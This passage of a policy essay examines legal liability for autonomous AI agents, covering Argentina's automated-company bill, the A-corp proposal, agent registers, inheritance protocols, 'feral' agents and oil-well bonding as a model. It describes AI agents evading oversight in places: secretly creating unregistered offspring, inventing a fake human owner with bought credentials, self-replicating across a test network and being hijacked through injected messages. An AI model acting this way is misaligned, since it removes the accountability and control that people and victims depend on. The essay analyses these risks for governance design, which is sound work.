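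But a "person" in this sense can be another company. El Cronista explains that Argentine law already does not recognise a company without persons, who can be either human beings or legal entities that humans represent. Marval adds that the bill would let one single-owner company own another. An automated company could therefore be several layers away from the nearest human.

An automated company would answer for its own debts. Article 14 makes it liable, with its own assets, for harm its AI agents cause, according to *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Shareholders would normally risk only what they had invested. The Next Web reports that lawyers think a director who sets up or supervises an AI system would still be answerable for what it does.

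The bill has a separate, stricter format for decentralised autonomous organisations, which would need human administrators. The promoter who founded one would have unlimited liability for its early obligations. That liability would end once the organisation was properly registered, so it would not cover a loss like D's, seven years after launch. The organisation would also dissolve if its members permanently lost access to its main program through no fault of their own. The program might keep running after that, and the people it harmed would no longer have an organisation to sue.

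The federal minister for deregulation, Federico Sturzenegger, defended the plan in the Senate on 24 June. He saw no reason to think automated companies would be less safe than others, according to *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* (Ybarra, 2026). *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026) lists the objections as liability, state control, money laundering and jobs. The bill then stalled until 11 August, when the governing party revived the committee debate.

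About a week later, the government backed down on the main point. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reports that companies using AI will have to name a responsible person. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing bloc in the Senate, said the new text would require a human being or a legal entity to take responsibility, and that the board would need at least one legal entity competent to control the automated systems.

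That wording could defeat its own purpose. An automated company is also a legal entity, so one could serve as the responsible person for another unless the final text excludes this. Bullrich also spoke of "responsables físicos", meaning human beings, so the drafters may intend a stricter rule. On 20 August the bill was still before the Senate's General Legislation Committee, which planned several more weeks of debate, and there is no sign of a vote since.

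### Milei and his critics

In *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Oficina del Presidente, 2026), a reply to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, Milei argues that legal personhood gives an activity assets that creditors can claim against. If AI-run firms are riskier than human ones, as Harari believes, Milei argues that victims need identifiable assets even more. If an AI cheated him, he would rather have such assets to claim against than "no protection at all". He adds that a court could fine or dissolve an automated company like any other.

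This is a good argument against leaving agents outside the law, as D shows, since the stranger currently has no one to sue for D's $60,000. But it shows only that a company is better than nothing. Milei also wants the owners to have limited liability, which he calls a precondition for AI systems that exercise independent judgment in unpredictable environments, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*. Investors take more risks when they can lose only their stake, which is partly why limited liability has been so useful. Suppose D belonged to an automated company and its trading had a 10% chance of costing strangers $900,000. The expected harm would be $90,000, but the owner would face only a 10% chance of losing D's $60,000, an expected loss of $6,000, and so could expect to profit from any strategy that earned more than that.

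Harari's main objection, according to Buenos Aires Times (2026), is that AI executives could ruin companies and dismiss workers unfairly without consequences, because no prison can hold them. Milei replies that Harari contradicts himself by also predicting that an AI would do anything to avoid bankruptcy. Milei reasons that if bankruptcy is death to an AI, the AI should be more cautious than a human manager who risks only prison.

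Both predictions could be true at different times. An agent with healthy savings has a reason to protect them, but one that is nearly broke has little left to lose and may break the law if that looks like its best chance of staying solvent. Bankruptcy is also less final for software, because the company can dissolve while a copy of the agent continues under another name.

Milei and Harari also disagree about the Dutch East India Company, which Milei had cited as a model. The Next Web reports that Harari pointed out the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and ruled the region as a private empire. Milei answers that a state had given the company its army and its power to govern, and that an ordinary company would have neither. That distinction is fair, but a company can commit fraud or trade carelessly without an army. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, rejects the premise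 of the bill and thinks AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop.

### Laws that deny AI personhood

Some legislatures agree with Suleyman. Idaho barred personhood for AI, animals and features of the environment in 2022. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah barred its government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person. The European Parliament suggested a status of "electronic persons" for advanced robots in 2017, but in 2020 it advised against giving AI systems legal personality.

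Laws that ban AI personhood have some sensible aims. LoPucki points out that a company controlled by an algorithm could claim a company's rights, including rights to privacy, free speech and campaign spending. But a ban probably would not stop Bayern's scheme, in which the company is the legal person and the algorithm only makes its decisions. It would do more to block the proposal that a court treat an ownerless agent like D as a defendant. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also stop AI from owning property or serving as a company's director or manager. A rule about who may control a company would address the problem more directly, but it would not cover an agent that has a wallet and no company.

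### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a new kind of company that humans own and AIs run. They designed it to answer two questions about identity.

Thin identity links an AI's action to a human being, which gives a victim or prosecutor a person to investigate. It resembles the rules that require banks to check who their customers are. Owners are not automatically liable for all the harm an AI causes, but they may be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

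Thick identity separates one AI agent from another, so that the law can sanction the right one. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog article, the same authors compare an agent to a Walmart employee who goes rogue. The law does not necessarily make Walmart's shareholders pay, but it holds the employee liable because he knows what he is planning and can choose not to do it. They think the law could similarly steer an AI agent by making its goals harder to reach when it misbehaves. That works only if the penalty falls on the agent that misbehaved, and agents that copy, split and merge are hard to tell apart.

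The A-corp works through a digital certificate. When somebody forms an A-corp, the government issues a secret key that identifies it, much as cryptographic keys identify banks' websites. The human owner gives the key to an AI manager, which can then sign contracts, borrow money and spend the company's assets. The manager can also grant narrower permissions to other agents. If A had managed an A-corp, it might have let B spend $500 a month on servers but not take out loans. The law would not treat an act done without the certificate as the A-corp's.

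That last rule works better for contracts than for wrongs. A seller can insist on seeing a certificate, but an agent that breaks into a network has good reason not to show one. The victim would have to connect the break-in to the A-corp some other way, for example by finding out which company's certificate was used to rent the server. This might work with a large commercial host, but it would be much harder with a decentralised market that takes anonymous payments.

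Arbel, Goldstein and Salib think Milei has the right instinct but say Argentina's bill would give automated companies "a label, not a leash". They would add a public digital register, certificates and disclosure of the humans who ultimately own each company. According to PYMNTS, Milei has said that owners must be disclosed, but the three say the bill leaves this out. The disclosure requirement may come from other Argentine rules, but victims would be safer if it were in the bill.

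### Whether scarce resources make agents coherent

The most ambitious claim for the A-corp is that the law would not need to decide which agents to treat as a single agent. An AI needs money and computing power to pursue any goal, and the A-corp would hold both. The manager would therefore share real authority only with agents whose goals match its own, and test and monitor every new agent it created. Companies whose managers chose badly would waste their resources and go out of business. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving companies to behave like single agents with stable goals, and to obey the law because fines would take resources they want.

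The argument depends on A-corps holding the resources. The law may not recognise an agent's ownership of a wallet, but C can still spend its $300,000 because it has the key. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption will not be enough and want legal mandates, including compulsory registration in high-stakes fields such as finance and healthcare. Many honest businesses might adopt the form without a mandate, since customers would want someone to sue, but the agents that most need watching would be the least likely to join.

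A manager may also want to control its agents but be unable to. OpenAI had strong reasons to monitor its own agents, yet it says it learned of the attack on Hugging Face from the victim. Copies can also diverge quickly, as Spore.fun's Adam and Eve did, so giving them broad powers because they are copies could soon prove a mistake. An AI manager might monitor other AIs better than people do, since it can read their messages as fast as they write them, but no one has yet shown this advantage in a company with real money.

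Spore.fun is also a rough test of how markets select agents. All except one of its agents soon stopped, but snipers seem to have eliminated many of them, and the survivor had the advantage of launching first. The agents that last in a market may be lucky, early or popular, and not necessarily the best governed.

Even a perfectly coherent A-corp might behave badly, just as a well-run criminal gang does despite its stable goals and internal discipline. An A-corp as poor as D would also have too little to lose for fines to deter it. Fines are more likely to deter large A-corps that expect to stay in business for years.

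*The Static Agent Assumption*, a critique of the A-corp, disputes that an AI agent stays the same kind of agent long enough to be deterred. It argues that agents trained with rewards for answers a computer can check shift between more and less deliberate, goal-directed behaviour within a single task. A penalty designed for careful planning might then have no effect during the automatic steps in which most of the harm occurs. This objection seems weaker than it first appears, because company employees also alternate between planning and habit, and a fine on the company still gives its managers a reason to change the routine.

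The critique's point about timing is harder to answer. Selection removes a badly governed A-corp only after it has failed, and a fast agent can do a lot of harm before then. On this view, the A-corp puts a price on harm afterward but does little to prevent it. The paper also warns that a mandatory A-corp system would be hard to reform later, and gives it a projected score of 0.75 on an index of institutional lock-in. The general worry is reasonable, but nobody can measure how hard it will be to change a system that does not yet exist.

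The critique's alternative, the "Responsibility Ramp", would set liability by how an agent was operating when it caused harm, and trace blame to whoever configured the harmful objective. In Mara's case that was B, which told D simply to make as much money as possible and has shut down. The A-corp would do better in this case because it involves looking for an owner as well as the source of the instruction. The two approaches are partly compatible, and the critique recommends adopting the A-corp's cryptographic register separately.

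### When an A-corp's owner dies

If Mara had put A in an A-corp in 2027 and owned the shares herself, the company would have survived her death in 2029. The shares would have passed to the person administering her estate and then to her heirs, so the company would always have had an owner, which is an improvement on what happened to C and D.

The change in ownership may go unnoticed, because the AI manager already holds the certificate and does not need an owner to keep trading. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib want such changes to be recorded publicly, but news of Mara's death may not reach the manager, and her family may not know that she owned an A-corp. The register could therefore list her as the owner for years after her death.

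Her heirs might also refuse the shares. Ordinary shares are rarely worth refusing, because a shareholder can lose no more than the shares are worth. An A-corp's owner could lose more, because a court might hold the owner liable for harm the owner could reasonably have prevented. Suppose an heir expects a 10% chance that the company will cause a $900,000 loss, and a one-in-three chance that a court would then make the heir pay whatever the company could not. If the company holds $60,000, the inheritance is worth about $26,000 on average and the heir should accept. If it holds $20,000, accepting would cost the heir about $11,000 on average. Heirs would therefore tend to refuse the A-corps with the least money to compensate anyone harmed.

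In American law, an heir who refuses property is generally treated as having died before the owner, so the property goes to the next in line. If every heir refuses, it normally goes to the state, which may be as reluctant as the Crown to own a risky trading program. An heir who could revoke the certificate immediately would have much less reason to refuse, because they could accept the shares, stop the agent and keep the money. The law could also suspend the certificate of any A-corp without a living, identifiable owner, with a grace period for agents that other people depend on. The manager would then have a strong reason to find out whether its owner was alive.

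### When one A-corp founds another

If A can form an A-corp for B, and B can form one for D, the requirement of human ownership could mean either that a human must own each A-corp directly or that a human at the top of the chain is enough. Direct ownership is safer but would slow down a business that creates agents every few minutes. Ordinary groups of companies use indirect ownership, and it would have helped the stranger a great deal.

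Suppose each of Mara's agents had its own A-corp, and each A-corp owned the ones it founded. When F bought the shares in A's company in 2030, it would also have indirectly acquired B, C and D. When B closed, its shares in D would have passed to A. In 2034 the stranger could have traced ownership from D to F without proving that F continued Mara's business. The table shows what the stranger could recover, assuming F is solvent and a court can reach the money in D's wallet.

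| D's legal form | Owner in 2034 | Stranger recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Memberless company | None | $60,000 |
| A-corp, and F could not have prevented the loss | F, through A | $60,000 |
| A-corp, and F could reasonably have prevented the loss | F, through A | $900,000 |

C's $300,000 is unavailable in every row, because companies in the same group do not normally pay each other's debts. An A-corp could exploit this by putting each risky task in a new company with almost no money. People do the same with ordinary companies, but an AI manager could form hundreds in a day if registration were automatic.

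Courts sometimes make a parent company pay when it has misused a subsidiary. A separate bill in the lower house of Argentina's Congress would hold a parent responsible if it used a company it controlled to harm creditors, workers, the tax authorities or other outsiders. But the victim would have to prove misuse, which is difficult when no human made the decision and the relevant agent may have been deleted.

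A simpler rule would make every A-corp guarantee the debts of the A-corps it founds until a human agrees to own the new company directly. An A-corp could still create as many helpers as it wanted, but it could not protect its own money by putting them in separate companies. The rule would discourage some harmless experiments, and it would fail if the founding company had run out of money. It would also need a ban on A-corps that own each other in a circle, since such a group could meet every requirement for an owner without any human in it.

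## Registers, delegation records and appointed heirs for AI lineages

When Mara's company closed, its liquidator sold A and missed B and C, because the company's files didn't record what A had created. Putting each agent in its own company would help only if somebody knew which companies existed. A register of agents could supply that information, and several researchers have worked out what it should contain. One speculative proposal would also require every owner to name an heir.

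### What the record would contain

A useful record of a lineage needs five entries for each agent. The table fills them in for D.

| Entry | D's record | What it could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A key that no other agent uses | Investigators could tell D from a copy of D |
| Creator | B, with B's signature | The stranger could trace D through B and A to Mara's company |
| Limits | No permission that B lacked | D could not have traded unless B could |
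| Expiry date | No later than B's | D would have lost its permissions unless someone renewed them |
| Named person | Mara, and a replacement if she died | The stranger would have had someone to contact |

A register has to identify each agent, but many organisations don't yet give their agents separate identities. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared access keys, which makes it hard to tell one agent's actions from another's. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an identity with four parts: a fingerprint of the model, a profile of the agent's behaviour, a cryptographic key, and a time-limited grant of authority from a human. The fingerprint and the profile could reveal a secret change of model. But agents also change models for legitimate reasons, often to save money, so an agent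 would need a way to report the change and keep its identity.

The link between a child agent and its creator should carry both of their signatures. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) includes the creator's signature and examines what happens if someone steals the child's key. A thief with only that key could pose as the child but could not give it a false creator.

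*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) gives every agent below the top exactly one authorising parent and allows no mergers. It records the source of copied code separately, because copying an agent's code does not transfer the agent's authority. An outsider's fork of D would get none of D's permissions, but the record would still be useful because the fork might share any dangerous fault that D had. The system can also cut off a whole branch permanently. Cutting off B would end D's authority too, without affecting A or C.

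*L3M* (2026), a system for running agents that extend themselves, enforces limits on what agents can pass to their children. When an agent asks to create a child with permissions that exceed its own, the system refuses the request instead of trimming it. A human sets the permissions at the top of the tree, and no agent can change them. Parents also lend their children part of their own resource budget. If A had 1,000 units and lent 400 to B, and B lent 150 to D, the lineage could still use only 1,000 in total.

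This kind of budget does not limit what an agent earns from outsiders or how much harm it does. D's customers would still have paid it, and D caused a $900,000 loss while holding only $60,000.

In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the system trims an excessive request and flags it in the log. The log also records that the instruction came from material an agent had retrieved. If an agent requests a permission that nobody in its chain ever had, an outsider has probably inserted an instruction, much as spammers convinced a Spore.fun agent that it owned someone else's token.

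### What present protocols cannot prove

L3M can enforce these rules because its agents run inside it. Agents that deal with many companies have to rely on shared standards, which were built for people.

OAuth, the main delegation protocol, lets a user give an app limited access to an account, and the service that holds the account can check both the permission and its limits. This works for one step of delegation, but Otsuka and colleagues found that no deployed protocol can prove which human authorised which agent to do what at the third or fourth step. D is at the third step, after A and B.

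Part of the problem is that no widely used credential carries a verifiable history of the chain. Services also lack a common vocabulary for permissions. If B has permission to "manage orders" at one company and D asks to "trade" at another, no program can reliably tell whether D is asking for more than B had. A draft internet standard would help with this, but in April 2026 its security section was still a placeholder ("TODO Security").

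Signatures also have limits that better standards won't remove. If a stranger hijacks an agent through a message, the agent's credentials stay valid. Several copies of an agent can present the same credential. Secure hardware makes this harder but doesn't rule it out.

These gaps may matter less to the stranger than to a payment service that has to approve a transaction within a second. In a civil case, the stranger only needs to show that D more likely than not descends from A, and can use server logs and payment records to do so. But those records would have to survive until 2034, and B, the link between D and A, has shut down.

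### Accept all the liability, or stop and ask

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind worry in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) that nobody will be accountable at the end of a long chain of delegation. They propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything the agents below it do or halt and ask its human principal for new authority.

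Elsewhere in the chain, liability depends on the contracts. If D's bad work cost A money, A would claim from B, and B would claim from D. The stranger has no contract with any of the agents or their owners, and so cannot claim this way.

Accepting liability means little if the agent cannot pay. An agent with no money loses nothing by promising to cover a $900,000 loss, so it has no reason to stop and ask instead. As software, it could not legally owe the money anyway. If B had accepted liability for D, its promise would have become worthless when B shut down.

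The promise could leave victims worse off. Tomašev and colleagues describe the accepted liability as "non-transitive", meaning that it does not pass to anyone else. A contract between two agents' owners cannot take away a stranger's rights. But if lawmakers made the firebreak a general rule, A's owner could answer a claim by saying that B is liable. A penniless agent would then shield a solvent company from claims by people the lineage had harmed.

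An agent should therefore be allowed to accept liability only up to an amount that a solvent party has guaranteed or that the agent has set aside and cannot spend. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to post a financial stake before starting a task, but that stake is meant to settle disputes over whether the agent did the work properly. A stake large enough for that purpose could be far too small to compensate an injured outsider.

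Having B stop and ask permission before creating D would have worked better in Mara's case. If she was already dead, nobody could have given permission and D would never have existed. If she was alive, she would have learned about D, and her estate would find it harder to argue that she could not have foreseen the harm.

However, people who receive dozens of such requests a day will approve them without reading them. Tomašev and colleagues warn against putting humans in a chain merely to absorb liability, which the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". They suggest stricter firebreaks for actions that nobody can undo. Creating an agent whose wallet no human can freeze seems to be a good example.

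### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

Blycha and colleagues propose putting agents in an official register and checking their authority before they act. Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture ties each agent to an identified person or company and to contracts that software can read. A program called a legal interlock compares the agent's significant actions with those contracts. It can allow an action, refuse it or refer it to the responsible person.

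Creating another agent is one of these actions. The interlock allows it only if the new agent immediately gets its own entry beneath its creator's. The responsible person decides in advance how many agents an agent may create and how many levels deep, which models and hosts the new agents may use, how much they may spend and when their credentials expire. An agent may not approve requests from agents it created. If a lineage sends the responsible person requests faster than the agreed rate, the interlock can stop the lineage from creating more agents until the person has caught up.

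The caps on number and depth interact. If each agent may create three others, two levels of descent allow at most 13 agents (1 + 3 + 9), while five levels allow 364. The larger lineage is much more likely to include at least one agent that causes serious harm. D is two levels below A, so Mara could have ruled out its creation by allowing only one level.

An agent might still create others in secret. The contracts can make the responsible person liable for anything unregistered offspring do, which would have given Mara a reason to watch what A created. After 2030, though, the responsible person would have been a dead woman or a dissolved company. Blycha and colleagues also leave for later work how the recorded terms affect liability to outsiders like the stranger.

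They also consider what they call the orphan agent, whose deployer has died, dissolved or never existed. They argue that if only registered agents can do business, an agent with no responsible person never enters the lawful economy, and "the question of who answers for it does not arise". That may be true of an agent that never had an owner, but Mara's agents would have had one when they registered, and the register could still have named her five years after her death. Registration would therefore also need an expiry date.

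Even an out-of-date register would have helped in 2030. The liquidator would have found B and C listed under A, along with D if it existed by then, and could have sold the agents to Firm F or revoked their credentials. Revoking B's credentials would also have stopped D.

The scheme cannot control open-weight models, which anyone can download, once they run on machines outside the register. Blycha and colleagues admit this and cite Anthropic's study of self-replication, in which an openly available model spread to every machine in an eight-machine test network in four trials out of five, although the researchers had made breaking in trivially easy. Each generation also left notes for the next, and the success rate for getting the model running on new hardware rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% in later generations.

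An unregistered copy would still need electricity, computing power and probably money. Businesses that check the register could refuse to deal with it, so it would depend on those that don't check and on whatever it could steal. The register would therefore offer little protection at first and more as more businesses check it, which is a good reason to start it before unregistered agents become common.

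### Werbach's three tiers, and the first official registers

*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) relies more on incentives. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration also records facts such as who deployed the agent and its purpose, and rewards the deployer with legal protection. This protection is modelled on shareholders' limited liability, which courts can remove in cases of abuse. Full registration requires a surety bond (a guarantee of payment) and a dispute-resolution contract that both people and software can read.

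Blycha and colleagues want to block a forbidden act before it happens, whereas Werbach's scheme mostly deals with the consequences. Werbach's scheme would be easier to introduce because it doesn't require a government mandate or an interlock in every business. It would also give insurers the information they need to price the risk.

Mara might not have bothered to register, because her company already limited her liability. If D had basic registration, the stranger would have learned its number. Standard registration would have led the stranger to Mara or her company, but by 2034 she was dead and the company no longer existed. Only full registration would have provided any money, because its bond can pay out after the person who posted it has died. A $100,000 bond and D's $60,000 would together have covered about 18% of the loss.

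Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, sees registration as groundwork a legal system needs to make and apply more detailed rules. Some governments have begun to plan registration. In the United States, Senator Mark Warner wants a federal registry of trusted AI agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* reports that the AI AGENT Act would have the government's standards institute identify technical standards for authenticating agents.

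Estonia's draft plan would link an "agent code" to a person, so that officials could check whom an agent was acting for. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that experts expect security risks and doubt that the plan will meet its goals. The government has already narrowed the plan so that, at first, only individuals will be able to register, with one agent each. Under that rule, Mara could not have registered A through her company. If she had registered A in her own name, she could not have registered B, C or D as well.

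Agents that intend to break the law have little reason to register. Rajagopalan would presume an unregistered agent unlawful, like a stateless ship, and let any compliant business refuse to serve it. In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, soniafpearson likes the comparison but expects such checks to catch mainly agents that were already fairly law-abiding. Other agents could steal credentials, use private hardware or pay a person to open an account for them.

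Strict rules can also drive honest users away. Otsuka and colleagues describe employees whose useful agents lack the right credentials. When the company's systems block the agents, the employees run them elsewhere, where nobody logs what the agents do. It would be sensible to make basic registration quick and cheap, and to keep the heavier duties for agents that hold money or create other agents.

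### Naming an heir

A register can show who owned an agent, but someone else has to take over when the owner dies. Hu and Fangting sketch how this might work in the Agent Inheritance Protocol, their invented standard for the Ethereum blockchain. It builds on two real proposals from 2025. One gives agents a portable identity and reputation. The other lets owners of digital tokens record a will and appoint executors, who pass the tokens on after announcing the death and waiting a set period.

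Hu and Fangting see three options when an agent's owner dies:

- **Terminate the agent.** They reject this because a network designed to be unstoppable has no off switch.
- **Set it free.** They reject this because nobody would then answer for what it does.
- **Let somebody inherit it.** The invented standard takes this option and requires every agent to have a human owner or a community that governs it.

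They dismiss termination too quickly, at least for present agents. Spore.fun's developers had a kill switch, and most agents rely on a host that could cut them off.

Under the protocol, an owner names an heir and can change the choice at any time. Once a registry confirms the owner's death, the heir has a limited period to claim the agent. If no heir claims it, verified humans vote on a new owner. If too few people vote, the agent passes to a community-run commons, a digital version of escheat. The process also covers owners who lose their keys and organisations whose members stop voting.

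If Mara had owned A herself and named her sister as heir, her sister could have claimed A in 2029, and the stranger would have had a living person to approach in 2034. But each agent has its own entry and needs a human owner, so A would have had to list Mara as the owner of B and C as well. Her sister would have had to claim every agent separately. Owning D would not automatically make her sister liable for the loss, but she might be liable if she had ignored D for five years.

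If she had refused D and too few people had voted, the commons would have received it. The stranger might then have faced a loose group of volunteers with no obvious defendant, so whoever runs the commons would need a legal identity and some money.

The agent also keeps trading while it waits for its heir, so it may lose the inheritance or harm somebody, whereas ordinary tokens can sit in a wallet for months without hurting anyone. Freezing the agent's spending until the heir accepts would be safer, with exceptions for agents that people depend on.

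### How the protocol could fail

Hu and Fangting tested their design by playing both defender and attacker, with help from language models. Their first attacks exploit the proof of death. A thief could bribe the people who certify deaths to declare a living owner dead, then inherit her agents. Someone who held a dead owner's keys could hide the death and keep the agents' earnings.

The worst attack is murder, because an heir who automatically receives valuable agents when a particular person dies can profit by arranging that death. Ordinary wills and life insurance create the same temptation, so the law generally bars killers from inheriting. That rule is hard to apply when nobody knows who controls the heir's wallet.

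Hu and Fangting would require several certifiers to confirm an owner's death, each with money at stake. They would also delay every transfer to give the owner time to prove that she is alive. They regret that each safeguard brings back the kind of institution blockchains were supposed to replace. A legislature would have less reason to mind, since governments already register deaths.

In the last attack, the agent invents its own human owner. It sets up an empty organisation to act as its community, buys identity credentials on the grey market and hires people online to pass the fingerprint or face checks. It then presents a new wallet of its own as a verified human heir. When the real owner dies, ownership passes to that wallet, so the agent controls itself. Its papers are in order, but the paper's fictional officials cannot arrange a meeting with the new owner because no such person exists.

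An agent with D's $60,000 could probably afford such helpers. But they would be real people whom investigators could question, even if they knew little and owned even less. If owners had to appear before an official once a year, an invented owner would soon be exposed. The agent could still pay someone to appear, but the stranger could then sue that person.

Hu and Fangting conclude that the contest between identity checks and fraud never ends, because every stronger check makes a false identity more valuable. Using death as the trigger causes some of the difficulty. If an agent's permissions lapse unless a living owner renews them, nobody has to prove that the owner has died, and a false death certificate is worth much less to a thief. A thief with the owner's keys could still renew the permissions, so renewal should require more than a key.

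Agents on an open blockchain can also ignore the standard altogether. B wrote D's instructions and could simply have left the protocol out.

### Feral agents

Hu and Fangting call agents without principals "feral", comparing them to animals that descend from domesticated ones but live outside human control. Feral populations develop in new directions rather than turning back into their wild ancestors. They do damage because they are good at surviving, not because of any defect. Free-ranging cats, for example, kill an estimated 1.3 to 4 billion birds a year in the United States. D might similarly do harm because it is good at making money.

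Owners are responsible for their domesticated animals, but nobody is responsible for a wild animal until somebody captures it. Lawmakers have treated feral animals case by case, protecting mustangs but eradicating feral pigs. Hu and Fangting draw several possible policies from this history. The law could forbid owners to abandon their agents, which is roughly what the inheritance protocol does. It could let whoever captures an ownerless agent keep it, or have businesses refuse to deal with it. Lawmakers might also protect some agents because people grow fond of them.

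A reward for capture would give people a reason to look for agents like C. Anyone who gained control of C's wallet would have $300,000, whereas the liquidator had no particular reason to search for it. The rule works badly for D after the loss. Nobody would want D if they had to take on its debts, because it has $60,000 and a $900,000 claim against it. If the captor took D free of debts, the stranger would lose the $60,000.

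The law could instead pay captors a fee and hold the rest for victims. With a 10% fee, someone who captured both C and D would earn $36,000 and leave $324,000. The stranger would still have to establish a right to C's share.

Capturing an agent may also mean breaking into its software, and a bounty hunter who wrongly assumed the owner was dead would be committing theft. A public register with renewal dates would reduce that risk, because hunters could see which agents' registrations no living person had renewed.

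## Deposits, insurance and public funds for harm with no solvent defendant

Even if a register had led the stranger to D in 2034, D would have had only $60,000 to cover a $900,000 loss. Someone could have collected the rest earlier, while Mara was alive and her company was earning money. The United States already does this with oil companies and nuclear plants, whose hazards can outlast their owners. It has worked badly for oil wells, and it would be harder still with agents because they can create more agents.

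### Why people who cannot pay take too little care

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how people behave when they could cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000, because that is all they can lose. Such people therefore engage in too many risky activities and take too little care when they do.

In Shavell's model, x is the cost of taking care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, and ℓ is the loss. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)ℓ. But an owner whose assets y are less than ℓ, who must pay for any accident and is indifferent to risk, minimises x + p(x)y. The smaller y is, the less care the owner takes, and an owner with very few assets takes none.

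Suppose Mara's company has $60,000, and A has a 10% chance of causing a $900,000 loss. A $10,000 monitoring system would cut that chance to 2%. It would reduce the expected harm by $72,000 but the company's own expected payment by only $4,800, so a company that cared only about money would not buy it. If the company were liable regardless of fault, it would need more than $125,000 in assets for the system to be worth buying. If it were liable only when careless, $100,000 would be enough, because buying the system would remove its liability altogether. Shavell finds in general that the problem is less severe when liability depends on carelessness.

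Owners in this position also have little reason to buy insurance. If Mara's company bought a $900,000 policy, 93% of the premium would pay for losses that the company could never have paid itself. Governments can make insurance compulsory. Customers then take the right amount of care if insurers can see how careful they are and adjust premiums to match, but a fully insured customer takes no care if insurers can't do this.

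The alternative is to require a minimum level of assets, which *Minimum Asset Requirements* (Shavell 2002) describes as a trade-off. People with more to lose are more careful, but the rule also excludes some whose work would do more good than harm. For example, the owner of a chemical plant might easily be able to pay for the $100,000 of harm it causes on average, but not for the several million dollars of harm in a bad accident. *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* (Kim and Koh 2019) finds that when people can influence the size of an accident rather than its likelihood, it can be best to ban anyone who could not pay. AI agents fit both models, since monitoring makes a loss less likely and a spending limit makes it smaller.

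None of these incentives affects a dead owner. A rule may lead Mara to build safer agents in 2027, but after 2029 only the money she has already handed over can help the stranger.

### Bonds for oil and gas wells

An operator has to plug an oil or gas well that stops producing because an unplugged well may leak methane and pollute groundwater. Before drilling on federal land in the United States, a company must post a bond that the government can draw on if the company fails to clean up. The Bureau of Land Management, which leases the land, sets the amount.

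The bonds have been far too small. In 2018 they averaged $2,122 per well, according to GAO, Congress's auditor. By 2023 the average was $3,873, about 5% of the $71,000 the bureau estimates it costs to plug a typical well and restore the site, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Modernized Oil and Gas Bonding Protects American Taxpayers*. Actual costs vary widely. *Costs and Benefits of Decommissioning Orphaned Oil and Gas Wells* (Raimi and Cilento, 2026) reports an average of $67,000 across about 2,150 sites in six states, but five sites cost $1,000 and nine cost more than $1 million.

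A bond worth less than the clean-up also gives a company little reason to do the work, because walking away is cheaper. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Orphaned Wells Program Annual Report to Congress* (2025) reports over 141,000 documented orphaned wells on state and private land, and an estimated 250,000 to 740,000 undocumented ones nationwide. Congress provided $4.677 billion for the problem in 2021, and states had used their share to plug 10,257 wells by June 2025. At $67,000 each, plugging the documented wells alone would cost about $9.4 billion.

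Until 2024, a company could cover all its wells on federal land with one nationwide bond of at least $150,000. The average nationwide bond covered 295 wells and came to $671 per well, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. A company that had posted the minimum did not automatically have to add to the bond when it drilled another well. A flat deposit for an AI lineage would have the same fault, and an agent can create another much faster than a company can drill a well.

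In 2024 the bureau abolished nationwide bonds and raised its minimum bonds from $10,000 to $150,000 for a single lease, and from $25,000 to $500,000 for all of a company's leases in one state. Companies have until 22 June 2027 to meet the new statewide minimum, according to the Bureau of Land Management's *BLM extends regulatory deadlines for oil and gas leases*. They may never have to meet it, because in the bureau's *Oil and Gas Leasing* (2026), published in June, officials propose going back to $10,000 and $25,000 and ask whether to bring back nationwide bonds. Comments closed on 24 August, and there is no sign of a final rule.

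The officials argue that large bonds tie up money companies could spend on drilling, and that many small operators cannot get them at a reasonable price. They accept that smaller bonds could weaken the incentive to clean up, but say they can raise the bonds of risky operators when they review them, at least every five years. WORC's *BLM Oil and Gas Rule Revision*, part of a campaign against the change, quotes the bureau's own estimate that operators would save $7.4 million to $15.2 million a year and that the bureau and the public would lose $1.3 million to $3 million. These figures leave out the cost of environmental damage from wells that stay unplugged for longer. Even if reviews every five years are adequate for oil wells, they would be far too slow for a lineage like Spore.fun's.

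Texas provides better evidence that advance payment can work. In 2001 it began requiring drillers to buy private insurance for damage beyond their own assets. The American Economic Association explains that insurers set premiums according to a driller's finances and safety record, so the insurers at least partly met Shavell's condition. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small firms produced less and their environmental records improved substantially. Most of the production they gave up moved to larger firms with better records.

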